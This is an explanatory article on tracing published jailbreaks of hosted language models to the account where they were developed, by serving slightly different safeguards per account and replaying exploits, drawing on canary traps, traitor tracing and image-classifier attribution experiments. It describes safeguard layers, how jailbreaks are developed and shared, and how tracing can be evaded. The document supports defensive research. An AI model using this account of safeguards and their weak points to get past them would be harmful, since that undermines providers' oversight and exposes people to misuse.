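# Giving each account slightly different AI safeguards so that a published jailbreak reveals its source

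## Safeguards, jailbreaks and the idea of giving each account its own copy

One proposed way to trace attacks on a hosted language model to their source is to give each account slightly different safeguards. When someone publishes a text that gets past them, the provider (the company that runs the model and sells access to it) would test that text against every version and note where it works. The pattern would point to the account on which the attacker developed it.

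The proposal borrows from the older practices of spy agencies, which give each suspected leaker a differently worded document, and of cryptographers, who have worked out how a pay-television company can trace pirated decoders. Nobody appears to have published a test of the whole scheme on a deployed language model, so the evidence comes from image classifiers, a few experiments on language models, cryptographic theory and arithmetic.

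### What a request passes on its way to an answer

A request to a hosted chatbot passes through several layers. It arrives under an account, which identifies the user, their plan and any special permissions. The provider's software puts a system prompt before the request, a block of instructions (usually hidden from the user) about how the model should behave. An input classifier, a separate and usually smaller program, may then score the request for signs of harm. The model's developers have also trained it to refuse some kinds of request, and the effect of that training is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. An output classifier may score the answer as the model generates it and cut it short. If any layer blocks the exchange, the user gets a refusal, which can be a sentence from the model, a fixed notice or, in some products, an answer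 from a weaker model. A safeguard is anything a provider adds to this chain to stop harmful use.

Real products do not follow this order exactly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a September 2026 model, describes a two-stage check on cybersecurity requests. First, a probe, which is a small detector, screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and escalates whatever it flags as related to cybersecurity. A second language model, which Anthropic trained as a classifier, then examines the escalated traffic, and the system uses the outputs of both to decide whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces, a flagged request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The system prompt also contributes to safety. When Anthropic tested the same underlying model on its own chat site, the safety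 instructions in the system prompt improved its handling of harmful requests.

Anthropic deliberately gave Fable 5.1 a wide safety margin and accepted that its classifiers would continue to block some harmless requests. Anyone designing a scheme that changes the blocking threshold for some accounts has to consider these false refusals.

### Jailbreaks and how they get out

A jailbreak, or exploit, is an input that gets a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to prevent. People mostly find them by trial and error. In a May 2025 report on its stricter protections against weapons misuse, Anthropic reasoned that someone seeking a model's help to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon would need dozens of queries over weeks or months, and would therefore probably need jailbreaks. The company was most worried about "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many different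 requests. "Universal" refers only to the range of requests. Whether the same text also works on a differently protected copy of the model is a separate question, called transfer, and tracing depends on it.

People post jailbreaks on forums and social media, researchers publish them in papers, and working ones can also be sold privately. The provider needs the text to trace a jailbreak, so it can't trace one sold privately until it obtains a copy. Other people report the jailbreaks they find directly to the provider. Anthropic has a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks they discover in Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1.

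The best-known case of 2026 also involved that model. Within days of its release in June, according to CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it. The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from the model, and Anthropic cut off public access. The severity remained in dispute, and Anthropic described a potential narrow jailbreak that was not universal. Nobody needed to trace the jailbreak because officials already knew whose researchers had done it. Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a severity rubric. Quartz (2026) reports that it will score a jailbreak on capability gain, breadth of that gain, ease of weaponization and discoverability, with no criterion for where the jailbreak came from.

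### Marking each copy of a secret

Tom Clancy coined the term canary trap in his 1987 novel *Patriot Games* for a technique that intelligence agencies already used and MI5 called a barium meal test. In the novel, every summary paragraph of a secret paper has six versions, and each of the 96 numbered copies has its own mixture of them. When a newspaper quotes the paper, the agency looks up who had that wording. Quotations from three paragraphs can be enough to identify a copy, because six versions of each allow 216 combinations. The hero reckons that two can also be enough, but they allow only 36 combinations, so some copies must share a pair. A provider can use the same calculation to work out how many differently protected versions of a language model it needs to single out one account.

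Elections Alberta, the election agency of the Canadian province, gives its list of voters to registered parties. Its *Unauthorized Use of List of Electors* (2026) explains that each copy has features that identify its recipient. In April 2026, the agency said that a separate group, the Centurion Project, had used the Republican Party of Alberta's copy without authority. Western Standard's *Elections Alberta institutes updated petition verification policies* adds that this copy contained fake names and addresses, and that officials would now search petition signatures for them.

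The mark identified a copy and the party to which the agency had issued it. It did not show who else had received the list, so the agency had to get a court order requiring both organisations to name everyone they had given it to. Similarly, a jailbreak trace would at best identify the source account, on which somebody developed the exploit, and the person who later uses the exploit may be someone else.

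Canary traps also fail when recipients see each other's copies. Elon Musk reportedly tried one at Tesla in 2008 by sending employees slightly different versions of an e-mail. The company's general counsel then forwarded his own version to the staff, which gave them a copy they could leak without being identified.

Cryptographers turned the practice into a theory. A pay-television company encrypts its broadcasts, and each subscriber's decoder holds the keys that unlock them. A dishonest subscriber can sell pirate decoders containing copies of those keys. *Tracing Traitors* (Chor, Fiat and Naor, 1994) gave schemes for finding the source of such leaks, and the field is still called traitor tracing. Each subscriber gets a different set of keys that unlocks the same broadcast, so the keys in a captured pirate decoder identify the subscriber who leaked them. Several subscribers may mix their keys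 to hide, so cryptographers rate a scheme by how many colluders it can withstand while still identifying at least one.

The journal version, *Tracing traitors* (2000), by Chor, Fiat, Naor and Benny Pinkas, added more efficient schemes that trace only decoders whose success rate is above some threshold. Their reasoning was commercial, since hardly anyone wants a decoder that opens only a small fraction of the programmes. This applies only partly to jailbreaks. An exploit that works once in a hundred tries is of little use to a person typing by hand, but it may be good enough for someone who can retry automatically.

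### Tracing an attack that contains no copy

A pirate decoder must contain working keys to decrypt anything, and those keys are evidence of its source. A jailbreak is text that need not contain any part of the safeguards. Unless it happens to quote the system prompt, the only sign of the account behind it is the way it fits that account's safeguards. The attacker rewords a refused draft and tries again, often stopping at the first wording that works, and may never have tested that wording against any other set of safeguards.

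Computer vision offers a precedent for tracing an attack in this way. *Sitatapatra* (Shumailov, Gao and colleagues, 2019) deals with adversarial samples, which are pictures that an attacker has altered slightly so that an image classifier mislabels them. Its example is a firm that puts the same vision software into cameras for bank vaults and cheap cameras for the home. An attacker who cannot experiment in the vault buys the home camera, develops the picture there and uses it against the bank. The researchers built a different secret key into each copy of a classifier, mainly to stop such pictures from working on other copies. They found they could also often tell from a picture which copy the attacker had used, and they borrowed the cryptographers' term for this kind of tracing.

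Here, a component is any part of a language model's safeguards that the provider can set differently for different accounts, and a variant is one complete combination of settings. The provider first needs variants that differ in what they block. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier gives each request a harm score between 0 and 1, and that the cut-off for blocking is 0.60 for half the accounts and 0.70 for the other half. An attacker with a 0.70 account finds a wording that scores 0.66. Replay, which means running the published exploit against every variant, would show that it gets through at 0.70 and fails at 0.60, so the provider could set aside the 0.60 accounts as unlikely sources.

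But a jailbreak helps identify its source only if it depends on the difference between the accounts' cut-offs. If the attacker's wording happens to score 0.40, it gets through on every account, and the provider learns nothing about where it came from. This one component also can never rule out the accounts at 0.70, because any wording that passes the stricter cut-off also passes the looser one. The case for or against tracing depends largely on how often real jailbreaks rely on the particular settings of the account where they began, which these invented numbers can't show.

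The provider must also record which account had which variant, and when, because safeguards change often. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 and Fable 5.1 on September 1, and in between it adjusted the classifiers so that they blocked fewer requests by mistake. An exploit that surfaces in October may date from July, and to trace it the provider would need the July settings in a form it can still run.

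### Accounts that already get different safeguards

Serving one model under different safeguards is already common practice. Anthropic released Fable 5 together with Claude Mythos 5 and states that the two share the same underlying model. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passed certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and model distillation (training another model on its answers) to the weaker Opus 4.8, while a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers would get Mythos 5 with some of the safeguards lifted. The September pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, follows the same arrangement. The two have identical weights, and Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to individuals and organisations it has vetted.

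OpenAI does something similar for cybersecurity work. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives vetted defenders fewer refusals from its classifiers. In August 2026 it added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that defenders had kept running into refusals across the leading models. Fortune (2026) reported that only a small group of testers, including the US government, would have the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September flagship.

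The programme now goes by the name Daybreak and has two levels of approval, Blue and Red. A help page from OpenAI lists what each level unlocks, and a few of its entries show the pattern:

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | standard safeguards | reduced refusals | reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | standard safeguards | standard safeguards | reduced refusals |
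| GPT-6 Cyber | no access | no access | reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

These programmes adjust more than one layer of safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports that Blue access removes the system-level guardrails around GPT-5.6 Sol, while the model itself still refuses some requests that could serve attack as well as defence. OpenAI says more cautiously that Daybreak reduces refusals but does not remove all safeguards. Either way, the company can already change the outer checks for one customer without changing the model, or give another customer a different model. It can also do this request by request, since an approved user must have Daybreak switched on for the request in question, so a tracing record would need to show which safeguards applied to each request.

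All of this sorts users by permission and does not trace anyone. The tiers would also make poor tracing marks, because a very large number of accounts share the standard safeguards. The tiers differ in strictness too, so an exploit that beats the standard protections will usually beat the reduced ones. Replaying an exploit would therefore separate the tiers only when it failed under the standard safeguards. Tracing needs variants that are about equally strict but let different exploits through.

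No provider appears to have said publicly that it varies safeguards between accounts to trace jailbreaks. OpenAI's help page details who gets what but doesn't mention tracing. This is weak evidence that nobody does it. Elections Alberta says publicly that it marks its lists, and the warning may itself deter leaks. A language model provider might well prefer to keep quiet, because an attacker who knows about the variants can open a second account and compare them.

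## How a published exploit is traced to a variant

The provider first has to clean up the text of the published exploit. It then replays the exploit many times on every variant and counts the successes on each. It works out how probable those counts would be if the exploit came from variant A, from variant B and so on, and ranks the variants accordingly.

The closest worked version of this method is for images. *Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation and Deterrence* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a seller who gives each buyer a slightly different image classifier. When someone finds a picture that fools one of the copies, the seller runs it through all of them, compares their internal scores and names the copy with the strongest response as the source. Tracing a jailbreak takes more preparation than tracing a picture, and the results are noisier.

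### Preparing the text

A posted exploit may differ from the one the attacker used. The person who publishes it may add commentary, translate it, blank out a dangerous part or swap the harmful request for a mild one. The provider has to remove the additions and fill the gaps. If the exploit relied mainly on a missing line, it fails against every variant without that line. If the provider guesses the line and the guess suits some variants better than others, the success counts partly reflect the guess. The provider should also keep the original post, because a stray sentence may be a clue.

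Knowing when and on which product the attacker wrote the exploit helps the provider trace it, because the same model usually has different system prompts on a chat site and a programming interface. If the post gives neither, the provider has to replay the exploit under settings from several periods and products.

The provider should also replay the bare harmful request, without the jailbreak. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that repeating a harmful request several times without a jailbreak worked for half of the requests, as graded by a language model. If a variant sometimes answers the bare request, a successful replay of the exploit on that variant is weak evidence that the exploit caused the answer.

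### Replaying it on every variant

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The same exploit can therefore work on one attempt and fail on the next. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested 876 harmful requests on four small open models, 20 times each, at several temperatures. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests got different verdicts across the 20 runs. Even at temperature zero, where a model should always choose the most likely word, 5 to 12% of the requests got different verdicts, partly because of rounding on the graphics chips and partly because the grader graded inconsistently.

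Those were plain requests, but responses to jailbreaks also vary. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) scored ten answers to each jailbreak prompt from 0 to 1, and the scores for nearly one prompt in five covered the whole scale. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) describes a jailbreak that worked in only five of ten attempts on the model the attacker had tuned it against, although its method had a published success rate of 80%. Investigators would therefore learn almost nothing about a jailbreak's source by replaying it once on each variant.

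Thousands of answers also have to be judged as successes or failures, which requires an automated grader. The measured success rate can depend heavily on which grader is used. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, the repeated requests that scored 50% with a model as grader scored 100% under a check that only looked for typical refusal phrases. Such a check is even less reliable for tracing if the variants refuse in different words, because a check based on one variant's phrases will miss another's refusals and count them as successes.

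In most of these experiments the graders are language models, so they add randomness. Monteuuis and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful only if ten verdicts in a row were "harmful". For one attack method, raising the grader's temperature from 0 to 1 cut the measured success rate from 86% to 32%. At zero, the verdicts did not change between passes. The test set was small, so these figures are rough. Even so, a provider has good reason to set its grader's temperature to zero and use the same grader for every variant. A consistent grader can still be wrong, and Larsen's two graders agreed on only 89% of the answers that both had labelled.

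### From counts to a ranking

In a hypothetical example, a provider has four variants, A to D, and an exploit succeeds 80% of the time on the variant where the attacker developed it and 40% of the time on the others. The provider replays a posted exploit ten times on each variant, and it succeeds 4 times on A, 8 on B, 5 on C and 3 on D.

The likelihood of a source is the probability of seeing these counts if that source is the true one. Write *a* for the success rate on the source and *b* for the rate elsewhere. With *n* replays per variant, *s* successes on the suspected source and *t* successes on the other three together, the likelihood is proportional to

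a^s × (1 − a)^(n − s) × b^t × (1 − b)^(3n − t)

A further factor counts the orders in which the successes could have come, but it is the same for every suspect and drops out of the comparison. For B, the expression is 0.8⁸ × 0.2² × 0.4¹² × 0.6¹⁸. For C, it is 0.8⁵ × 0.2⁵ × 0.4¹⁵ × 0.6¹⁵. Both are tiny numbers, and only their ratio matters. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

L(B) ÷ L(C) = r^(8 − 5), where r = a(1 − b) ÷ b(1 − a)

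With these rates, *r* is 0.48 ÷ 0.08, or 6. Each additional success one variant has over another multiplies the odds that it, rather than the other, is the source by 6. B has three more successes than C, so the counts are 6³ = 216 times as probable if B is the source as if C is.

Bayes' rule turns these ratios into probabilities by bringing in what the provider believed beforehand:

P(B | counts) = P(B) × L(B) ÷ [P(A) × L(A) + P(B) × L(B) + P(C) × L(C) + P(D) × L(D)]

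If each variant was equally likely to be the source before the replays, the result is this:

| Variant | Successes in 10 | Likelihood compared with B | Probability of being the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 8 | 1 | 99.45% |
| C | 5 | 1/216 | 0.46% |
| A | 4 | 1/1,296 | 0.08% |
| D | 3 | 1/7,776 | 0.01% |

The starting probabilities can change this result a lot. Suppose the provider is only testing the scheme, so that C is its normal configuration with 97% of the accounts, while A, B and D have 1% each. If attackers are spread in those proportions, the same counts give B a probability of only 69%.

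The table also assumes that the source is one of the four. The attacker may have developed the exploit on another company's model, or on an old configuration that the provider can no longer run. In *Adversarial Attack Attribution*, Dotter, Xie and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to recognise which attack method and which model had produced an altered image. They noted that it lacked an "unknown" class and would benefit from one. The scoring rule of Fang and colleagues also lacks this option, because it always selects the copy with the highest score.

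For jailbreaks, the provider can add a fifth explanation, "none of these", under which the exploit came from elsewhere and works equally well on all four variants. In the example, 20 of the 40 replays succeeded, so a common success rate of 50% fits this explanation best. At that rate, the counts are only about 13 times as probable under B as under "none of these". If all five explanations start out equally likely, the probability of B drops from over 99% to about 92%. The provider's report should therefore give the whole ranking, including "none of these", and the starting probabilities used.

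An exploit that works equally well on every variant gives no evidence about its source, because all the likelihood ratios are 1 and Bayes' rule leaves the provider's initial probabilities unchanged. This holds whether the exploit succeeds every time or one time in ten. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes the extreme case, in which all buyers have identical classifiers and an attack on one always works on the rest.

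### Errors that more replays fix, and errors they don't

Some errors come from chance in the replays. In the four-variant example, if the exploit were replayed once against each variant, there would be only a 17% chance that it worked against the true source and no other. With ten replays per variant, the source has more successes than any other variant about 89% of the time, and with twenty, nearly 99% of the time.

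The number of replays needed depends on the gap between the two rates. If the rates are 80% and 40%, about seven replays per variant are enough, on average, to favour the source over any other single variant by 100 to 1. If they are 60% and 50%, it takes more than a hundred per variant. Larsen recommends one to ten samples, but that is to find a model's most common verdict on a request, which is easier than measuring a small difference between two rates.

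Grading mistakes narrow the gap between the success rates. If the grader gets one answer in ten wrong in each direction, a true 80% is measured as 74% and a true 40% as 42%. Each extra success then multiplies the odds by about 4 instead of 6. The provider can make up for this with more replays, as long as the grader errs equally often on every variant.

More replays can't correct an accidental fit, in which an exploit works better on another variant than on the one where the attacker wrote it. Say the attacker developed it on B, where it works 50% of the time, and it happens to work 80% of the time on C. After twenty replays on each variant, the provider will see about 10 successes on B and 16 on C, and the formula will give odds of more than 46,000 to 1 in favour of C. After forty, the odds against the right answer will be about two billion to one. The replays measure the success rates correctly,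 but the provider is wrong to assume that the source always has the highest one.

An exploit is more likely to fail when retested on its source variant if the attacker posted the first draft that worked, since one success may be luck. Monteuuis and colleagues found that when they kept only drafts that had succeeded ten times in a row, the later success rate on the same model rose by 12 to 30 percentage points. It is less clear whether this selection makes an exploit easier to trace. It could favor text that closely fits the source variant's safeguards, or text strong enough to work on every variant.

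The provider can measure accidental fit by running the whole procedure on exploits whose source is known. Its own testers would develop jailbreaks on variants chosen at random, and the provider would count how often the procedure picked the right one. Suppose it picks the wrong variant in one test out of ten, with no pattern to the errors, and all variants start out equally likely. Then even a perfect measurement of the success rates supports no more than 90% confidence in the variant it picks. The provider should report that figure instead of the 99.45% in the table. The result is reliable only if the testers work the way real attackers do, and nobody can be sure that they do. Fang and colleagues ran this kind of test on image classifiers.

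### Clues in the wording

Besides testing which variants an exploit works on, the provider can check its text for wording specific to one variant. An attacker who has extracted the system prompt may quote a sentence from it, or may tell the model never to use a particular refusal phrase. If only variant B has that sentence or phrase, the exploit points to B even if it works equally well on every variant.

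This clue adds another likelihood ratio to the calculation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20% of the exploits from B quote its special sentence, and that 0.1% of those from elsewhere do, because somebody copied it from a forum. Finding the sentence multiplies the odds for B by 200. Not finding it multiplies them by only about 0.8, since most attackers on B would not have quoted it. Anyone can delete the sentence before posting, and someone who has seen B's prompt can insert it into an exploit from another account to cast suspicion on B.

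*Snare* (2026) measures a related clue in suffixes, the odd-looking strings that automated attacks add to a request. Its defence steers the attack's search towards a set of rare "trap" strings, then computes what share of the prompt's tokens (the word fragments a model reads) comes from that set. The cut-off for calling a prompt traceable is based on how high this share gets by chance in ordinary prompts. To identify an account from this score, a provider would need a different trap set for each variant.

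Altered pictures can also be traced both by which copies of a classifier they fool and by marks the attack leaves in them. In tests with two attack methods, Fang and colleagues identified the source of every picture that fooled only one copy. They still traced 75 to 94% of those that fooled several, because the attack had left marks that the source copy's component responded to most strongly. A jailbreak would carry such a mark only if the provider had put something distinctive where the attacker's text is likely to pick it up.

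### The proof that an attack does not identify its attacker

Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026) proved in *SHERLOC* that an observed attack does not by itself determine who made it, which seems to rule out this kind of inference. The paper first appeared in March 2026 as *Identifying Adversary Characteristics from an Observed Attack*. They describe an attacker by knowledge (the model the attacker believes they face), capability (the changes they can make to the input) and objective (the result they want). One can compute the attacker's best attack from these three.

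The theorem concerns linear models, whose output is a weighted sum of their inputs. For any observed attack, if any two of the three characteristics are fixed in any way, some version of the third makes that attack the best available. For example, a loan applicant who inflates only her income on the form may believe that the lender's model gives income the most weight. She would submit the same form if she believed that savings counted for more but had no way of faking a bank statement.

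The proof constructs the missing characteristic. To explain the attack by the objective, it chooses a payoff that grows fastest in the direction of the observed change, and it does much the same with the weights of the model the attacker has in mind. For capability, it limits the same quantity that the attacker is trying to raise, so every change that reaches the limit is equally good, including the observed one. The observed change is then "best" only in the sense that no other allowed change is better, so this part of the theorem is weaker than the other two.

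The theorem's conclusion holds "without additional knowledge", and variants supply some. The theorem allows the attacker to have any model in mind, whereas a provider has a complete list of the variants it has served. The theorem neither rules out nor guarantees that one of those variants will explain the counts much better than the others. Choi and colleagues also say that outside information can narrow the candidates.

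The list doesn't specify the attacker's capability or objective, but the two success rates depend on both. Someone who stops at the first success leaves a different pattern from someone who also tests each draft on rival models and wants a text that works everywhere, so assuming that an exploit works 80% of the time at its source and 40% elsewhere means assuming something about how the attacker works. A careless attacker on B and a careful one on C could produce the same counts. Test exploits of known origin would show which patterns are common, but not which kind of attacker wrote the exploit in question.

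The experiments in the paper are less discouraging than the theorem for two of the characteristics, capability and objective. Choi and colleagues recovered both almost perfectly from many simulated attacks on polynomial models, in which the effect of a change depends on the rest of the input. Knowledge, which a tracing scheme needs to recover, was harder. On a scale where 0 is no better than the starting guess and 1 is as good as knowing the truth, their estimates of knowledge scored about 0.5 in tests with 12 input variables, and increasing the number of observed attacks from 100 to 5,000 hardly improved the score. They were estimating all the weights of an unknown model, which is harder than picking one from a short list, and their models were small numerical ones. Replay could do better, but the theorem gives a provider good reason to test its assumed success rates before it accuses anyone.

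### The account behind the exploit and the people who copy it

Replay uses only the text of the exploit, so if ten thousand people paste a jailbreak from a forum into their own accounts, replay gives the same ranking for every copy and still points to the source account. *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?* (2023) describes the same property for altered images.

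A provider therefore can't learn from replay who has misused the exploit. If it keeps conversations, it can search its logs for the published text, which would turn up the people who copied it and perhaps the author. Variants are more useful when the logs are gone or the author's drafts looked different from the published version. When logs exist, the provider can check one method against the other. If replay points to variant B, the provider can search the accounts on B, possibly a large number, for one that was sending drafts before the post appeared.

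Copying can also obscure the source. Someone whose account has variant C may take a jailbreak written on variant B, find that it fails, and reword it until it works. Replaying the new text may well rank C first. That is correct for the new wording, but it leads to the variant of the person who adapted the jailbreak instead of B, the variant of the person who devised it.

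## Experiments with image classifiers that differ from customer to customer

Researchers have tested tracing an attack to one customer's copy most thoroughly on image classifiers, in experiments from 2019 to 2024 that used models tiny by today's standards. The attacker is usually one of several buyers of slightly different copies, who develops an altered picture on their own copy and then uses it against another buyer. They can see the labels their copy gives but not its internal workings.

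Most of the pictures come from three standard collections. CIFAR-10 has ten categories of animals and vehicles, GTSRB has 43 kinds of German traffic sign, and mini-ImageNet has 100 categories.

### Giving each copy different weak points

The obvious way to make copies differ is to retrain the model for each buyer with different random choices. Zhang and colleagues trained ten copies this way and measured the replication rate, the share of pictures fooling one copy that also fool another. They tried three attack methods on CIFAR-10 and on the traffic signs. The rate was between 5% and 8% in five of the six combinations and 27% in the sixth. Each extra copy took about an hour to train on one graphics card, which is practical for a small classifier with a few dozen buyers but not for a large model with thousands.

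Their own method changes a trained classifier without further training. They attach a small add-on and add its score for each label to the classifier's own. The add-on responds to faint pixel patterns, which are set by a different secret number for each buyer. If an attacker wants a stop sign to be classified as something else, the quickest way to lower the "stop" score on their copy is to disturb the pattern that the add-on ties to that label. Another buyer's add-on ties "stop" to a different pattern, so the same disturbance usually has little effect on that buyer's copy.

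This cut the replication rate to 0.5% for one attack on the traffic signs, the best of the six results. For the same attack, the rate with separately trained copies was 6.5% in the paper's abstract and 7.0% in its results table. For another attack on the same signs, the rate was 8.4%, slightly worse than with separate training.

The add-on takes up 2 kilobytes per buyer and adds 0.4 milliseconds to the 3.5 milliseconds the model needs per picture. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 96.3% to 94.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 95.8% to 95.3% on the traffic signs. The drop on the traffic signs may be due to chance, since accuracy varied by more than that among the original copies.

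A version without the add-on needs almost no extra computation. It shuffles the classifier's own scores among the labels, in an order unique to each buyer, and adds the shuffled scores to the originals. However, between 8% and 34% of the attacks that succeeded on one copy still worked on another.

A low replication rate helps with tracing, because a picture that fools only one copy identifies that copy as the source. But even at a rate of 0.5%, a picture made on one copy would fool about 50 of 10,000 others, and replaying it on every copy would not show which one the attacker used. Zhang and colleagues suggested that the picture might also carry an imprint of the copy it was made on, but they left tracing to future work.

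### Making an attack carry a mark

Shumailov and colleagues had already found such imprints in 2019, more or less by accident. The secret key in each of their copies is a formula with a limit. Training penalizes the model whenever applying the formula to one of its internal values gives a result above the limit. Ordinary pictures then rarely exceed the limit, while altered ones often do, so the copy can flag them.

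To test how well the imprints identify a copy, the researchers built a separate program to identify which of four copies, each with a different key, an altered picture came from. They trained it on 5,000 pictures whose source they knew, then tested it on 10,000 new ones. An investigator using this approach would need sample attacks from every copy, made with the methods that real attackers use.

Fang and colleagues instead built the mark into the copies on purpose. All buyers share one main classifier, C, and buyer *i* also gets a small second network called a tracer, T_i. For a picture *x*, the copy's scores are

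M_i(x) = C(x) + α × T_i(x)

where α is a small weight, between 0.05 and 0.15 in the main experiments. The researchers trained the tracer so that slight noise in the picture changes its output a great deal. An attacker looking for the smallest change that flips the label will therefore find the tracer easier to move than the main classifier, and much of the change goes into moving it.

Every buyer's copy has the same tracer, but its outputs connect to the labels in a different order in each copy. Suppose an attacker wants a picture of a cat to be classified as a dog. On the attacker's copy, output 3 of the tracer counts towards "dog" and output 7 towards "cat", so the attack raises output 3 and lowers output 7. On another buyer's copy, the altered picture still changes those two outputs, but they count towards "ship" and "frog", so the balance between dog and cat hardly changes.

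To find the source, the investigator runs the picture through every copy and computes

T_i(x)[forced label] − T_i(x)[original label]

The copy with the largest difference is the source. The investigator doesn't need the unaltered picture, because the rule treats a copy's highest-scoring label as the one the attacker forced and its second-highest as the original label.

Tracing depended on the tracer's special training. When Fang and colleagues replaced the tracers with networks that had random settings, they traced only 15 to 33% of the pictures to the right one of five copies, where guessing would give 20%. With trained tracers and the same attack, they traced 90 to 98%. The random networks also made the copies different, but nothing in particular made an attack exploit those differences.

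*Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example* (Cheng, Min and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler mark. Each copy of the classifier has a secret random mask, a set of pixels that it always blanks out before classifying an image. Changing those pixels can't help the attacker, so the attack mostly leaves them unchanged, which reveals the copy it was made on.

*Identification of Collusive Adversaries from a Single Adversarial Example* (Hu, Cheng and Dou, 2024), a student project that Cheng supervised, gives the scoring rule for an investigator who has the original picture. The investigator subtracts the original from the altered version and, for each copy, averages the size of the changes at the positions that copy blanks out. The copy with the lowest average is the source.

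A made-up example shows why this works. Suppose each mask blanks a random half of the positions, and the attacker changes the visible positions by 4 steps of brightness on average and the blanked ones by 0. The average change across the positions blanked in the source copy is then 0. About half the positions blanked in any other copy were visible to the attacker, so the average for that copy is about 2. In practice the gap is less clean, because an attacker who can't see inside the copy has to estimate which changes help by trying random ones, and some of those random changes remain in the blanked positions.

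Cheng and colleagues also devised a method for investigators who don't have the original picture. This situation is more realistic for a defaced road sign, since there may be no photograph of the sign from the same angle and in the same light.

### How often the investigators found the right copy

The headline figures make the methods look about equally good, but the tests behind them differ a lot.

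| Experiment | Copies | Guessing | Pictures traced correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues, one attack method | 4 | 25% | 72% |
| Shumailov and colleagues, three attack methods | 4 | 25% | 40% |
| Fang and colleagues, four attack methods | 5 | 20% | 90–98% |
| Fang and colleagues, two attack methods | 10 | 10% | 94–99% |
| Hu and colleagues, two attack methods | 10 | 10% | 91–97% |

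Shumailov and colleagues report that their program recognised the source with 90% precision for one attack method, and with 81% and 85% for three methods together. Those numbers cover only the two copies whose keys differed most. Precision also makes the program look more successful than it was, because it measures only how often the program was right when it named one of these copies. With all three attack methods, it recognised fewer than 30% of the pictures that came from those copies.

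The program attributed most of the remaining pictures to the other two copies, whose keys were nearly identical. If each copy supplied a quarter of the pictures, as the published scores imply, the program attributed about 57% of all attacks to a single copy, and 70% of those attributions were wrong. The two near-identical copies were hard to tell apart, and they also blocked attacks poorly because attacks on one transferred easily to the other.

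The tracer results are much better, and even at the heaviest weight, the main classifier lost at most 0.75 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary pictures. Three of the four attack methods try random changes to find which direction lowers the score fastest, which leads them towards the tracer. The fourth, SurFree, instead uses the shape of the boundary between labels. Fang and colleagues traced only 70 to 86% of SurFree's pictures at the lightest weight, but 93 to 96% at the heaviest. The weight matters because a seller doesn't know in advance which method an attacker will choose.

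Hu and colleagues used a harder test in one respect, since they counted only pictures that fooled at least one other copy. Fang and colleagues counted all successful attacks, including the easy ones that worked only on the source. However, the masks reduced accuracy more. Blanking half of every picture lowered accuracy by about two percentage points for one type of model, but for another type it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91% to 81%, a loss few buyers would accept.

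All the figures in the table are for an attacker with a single copy. Both Fang and Hu found that tracing became much less accurate when one attack used two copies.

### How many different copies each method allows

None of these accuracy figures covers more than ten copies, and the tracer's design limits the number of buyers. Fang and colleagues require that the orders in which any two buyers' tracers connect to the labels agree for at most one label. In a classifier with K labels, an order can connect "cat" to any of K tracer outputs and "dog" to any of the remaining K − 1, which makes K(K − 1) possible pairs. Two buyers with the same pair would have orders that agree for two labels, so each buyer needs a different pair and there can be at most K(K − 1) buyers.

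The ceiling is 90 copies for the ten labels of CIFAR-10, 1,806 for the 43 traffic signs and 9,900 for mini-ImageNet. A seller may not be able to find that many suitable orders. Letting two orders agree on up to two labels would raise the ceiling for ten labels to 10 × 9 × 8, or 720, but the copies would be harder to tell apart.

Fang and colleagues found a way to raise the ceiling. They cut the picture into blocks and shuffle them differently for different buyers before the picture reaches the tracer. Each shuffling can be combined with each of the existing orders, so 20 shufflings would raise the ceiling from 90 to 1,800. With ten copies, the combined method traced 95 to 99% of pictures, about as many as before.

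Having 1,800 distinct copies does not guarantee that the source of an attack can be identified among them. Fang and colleagues found that the source copy's tracer responds differently to an altered picture, while the tracers of all the other copies respond much like one another. They used this finding to simulate tracing with two to ten copies, and the results matched those of real tests. They argue that the simulation could also predict the accuracy for many more copies.

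Their published figures allow a rough calculation. Take an accuracy of 96% with ten copies, which is about what they report for CIFAR-10, and assume that all innocent copies respond alike. If every picture is equally hard to trace, the source beats nine rivals with a probability of 0.96, and it beats 89 rivals with a probability of

0.96^(89 ÷ 9) ≈ 0.67

If instead 4% of the pictures can never be traced to the right copy and the rest always can, accuracy stays at 96% however many copies there are. Accuracy with 90 copies therefore lies between 67% and 96%. For 1,000 copies the same reasoning gives 1% to 96%, so the tests with ten copies provide almost no information about tracing on that scale.

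Random masks have no comparable limit, because a small colour picture has 3,072 values and there are an enormous number of ways to blank half of them. The code published with *Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example* includes a demonstration with 50 copies, in which the investigator gets one altered picture from each. All copies share most of the model and only the early layers need separate training, which reduces the computing needed for each buyer.

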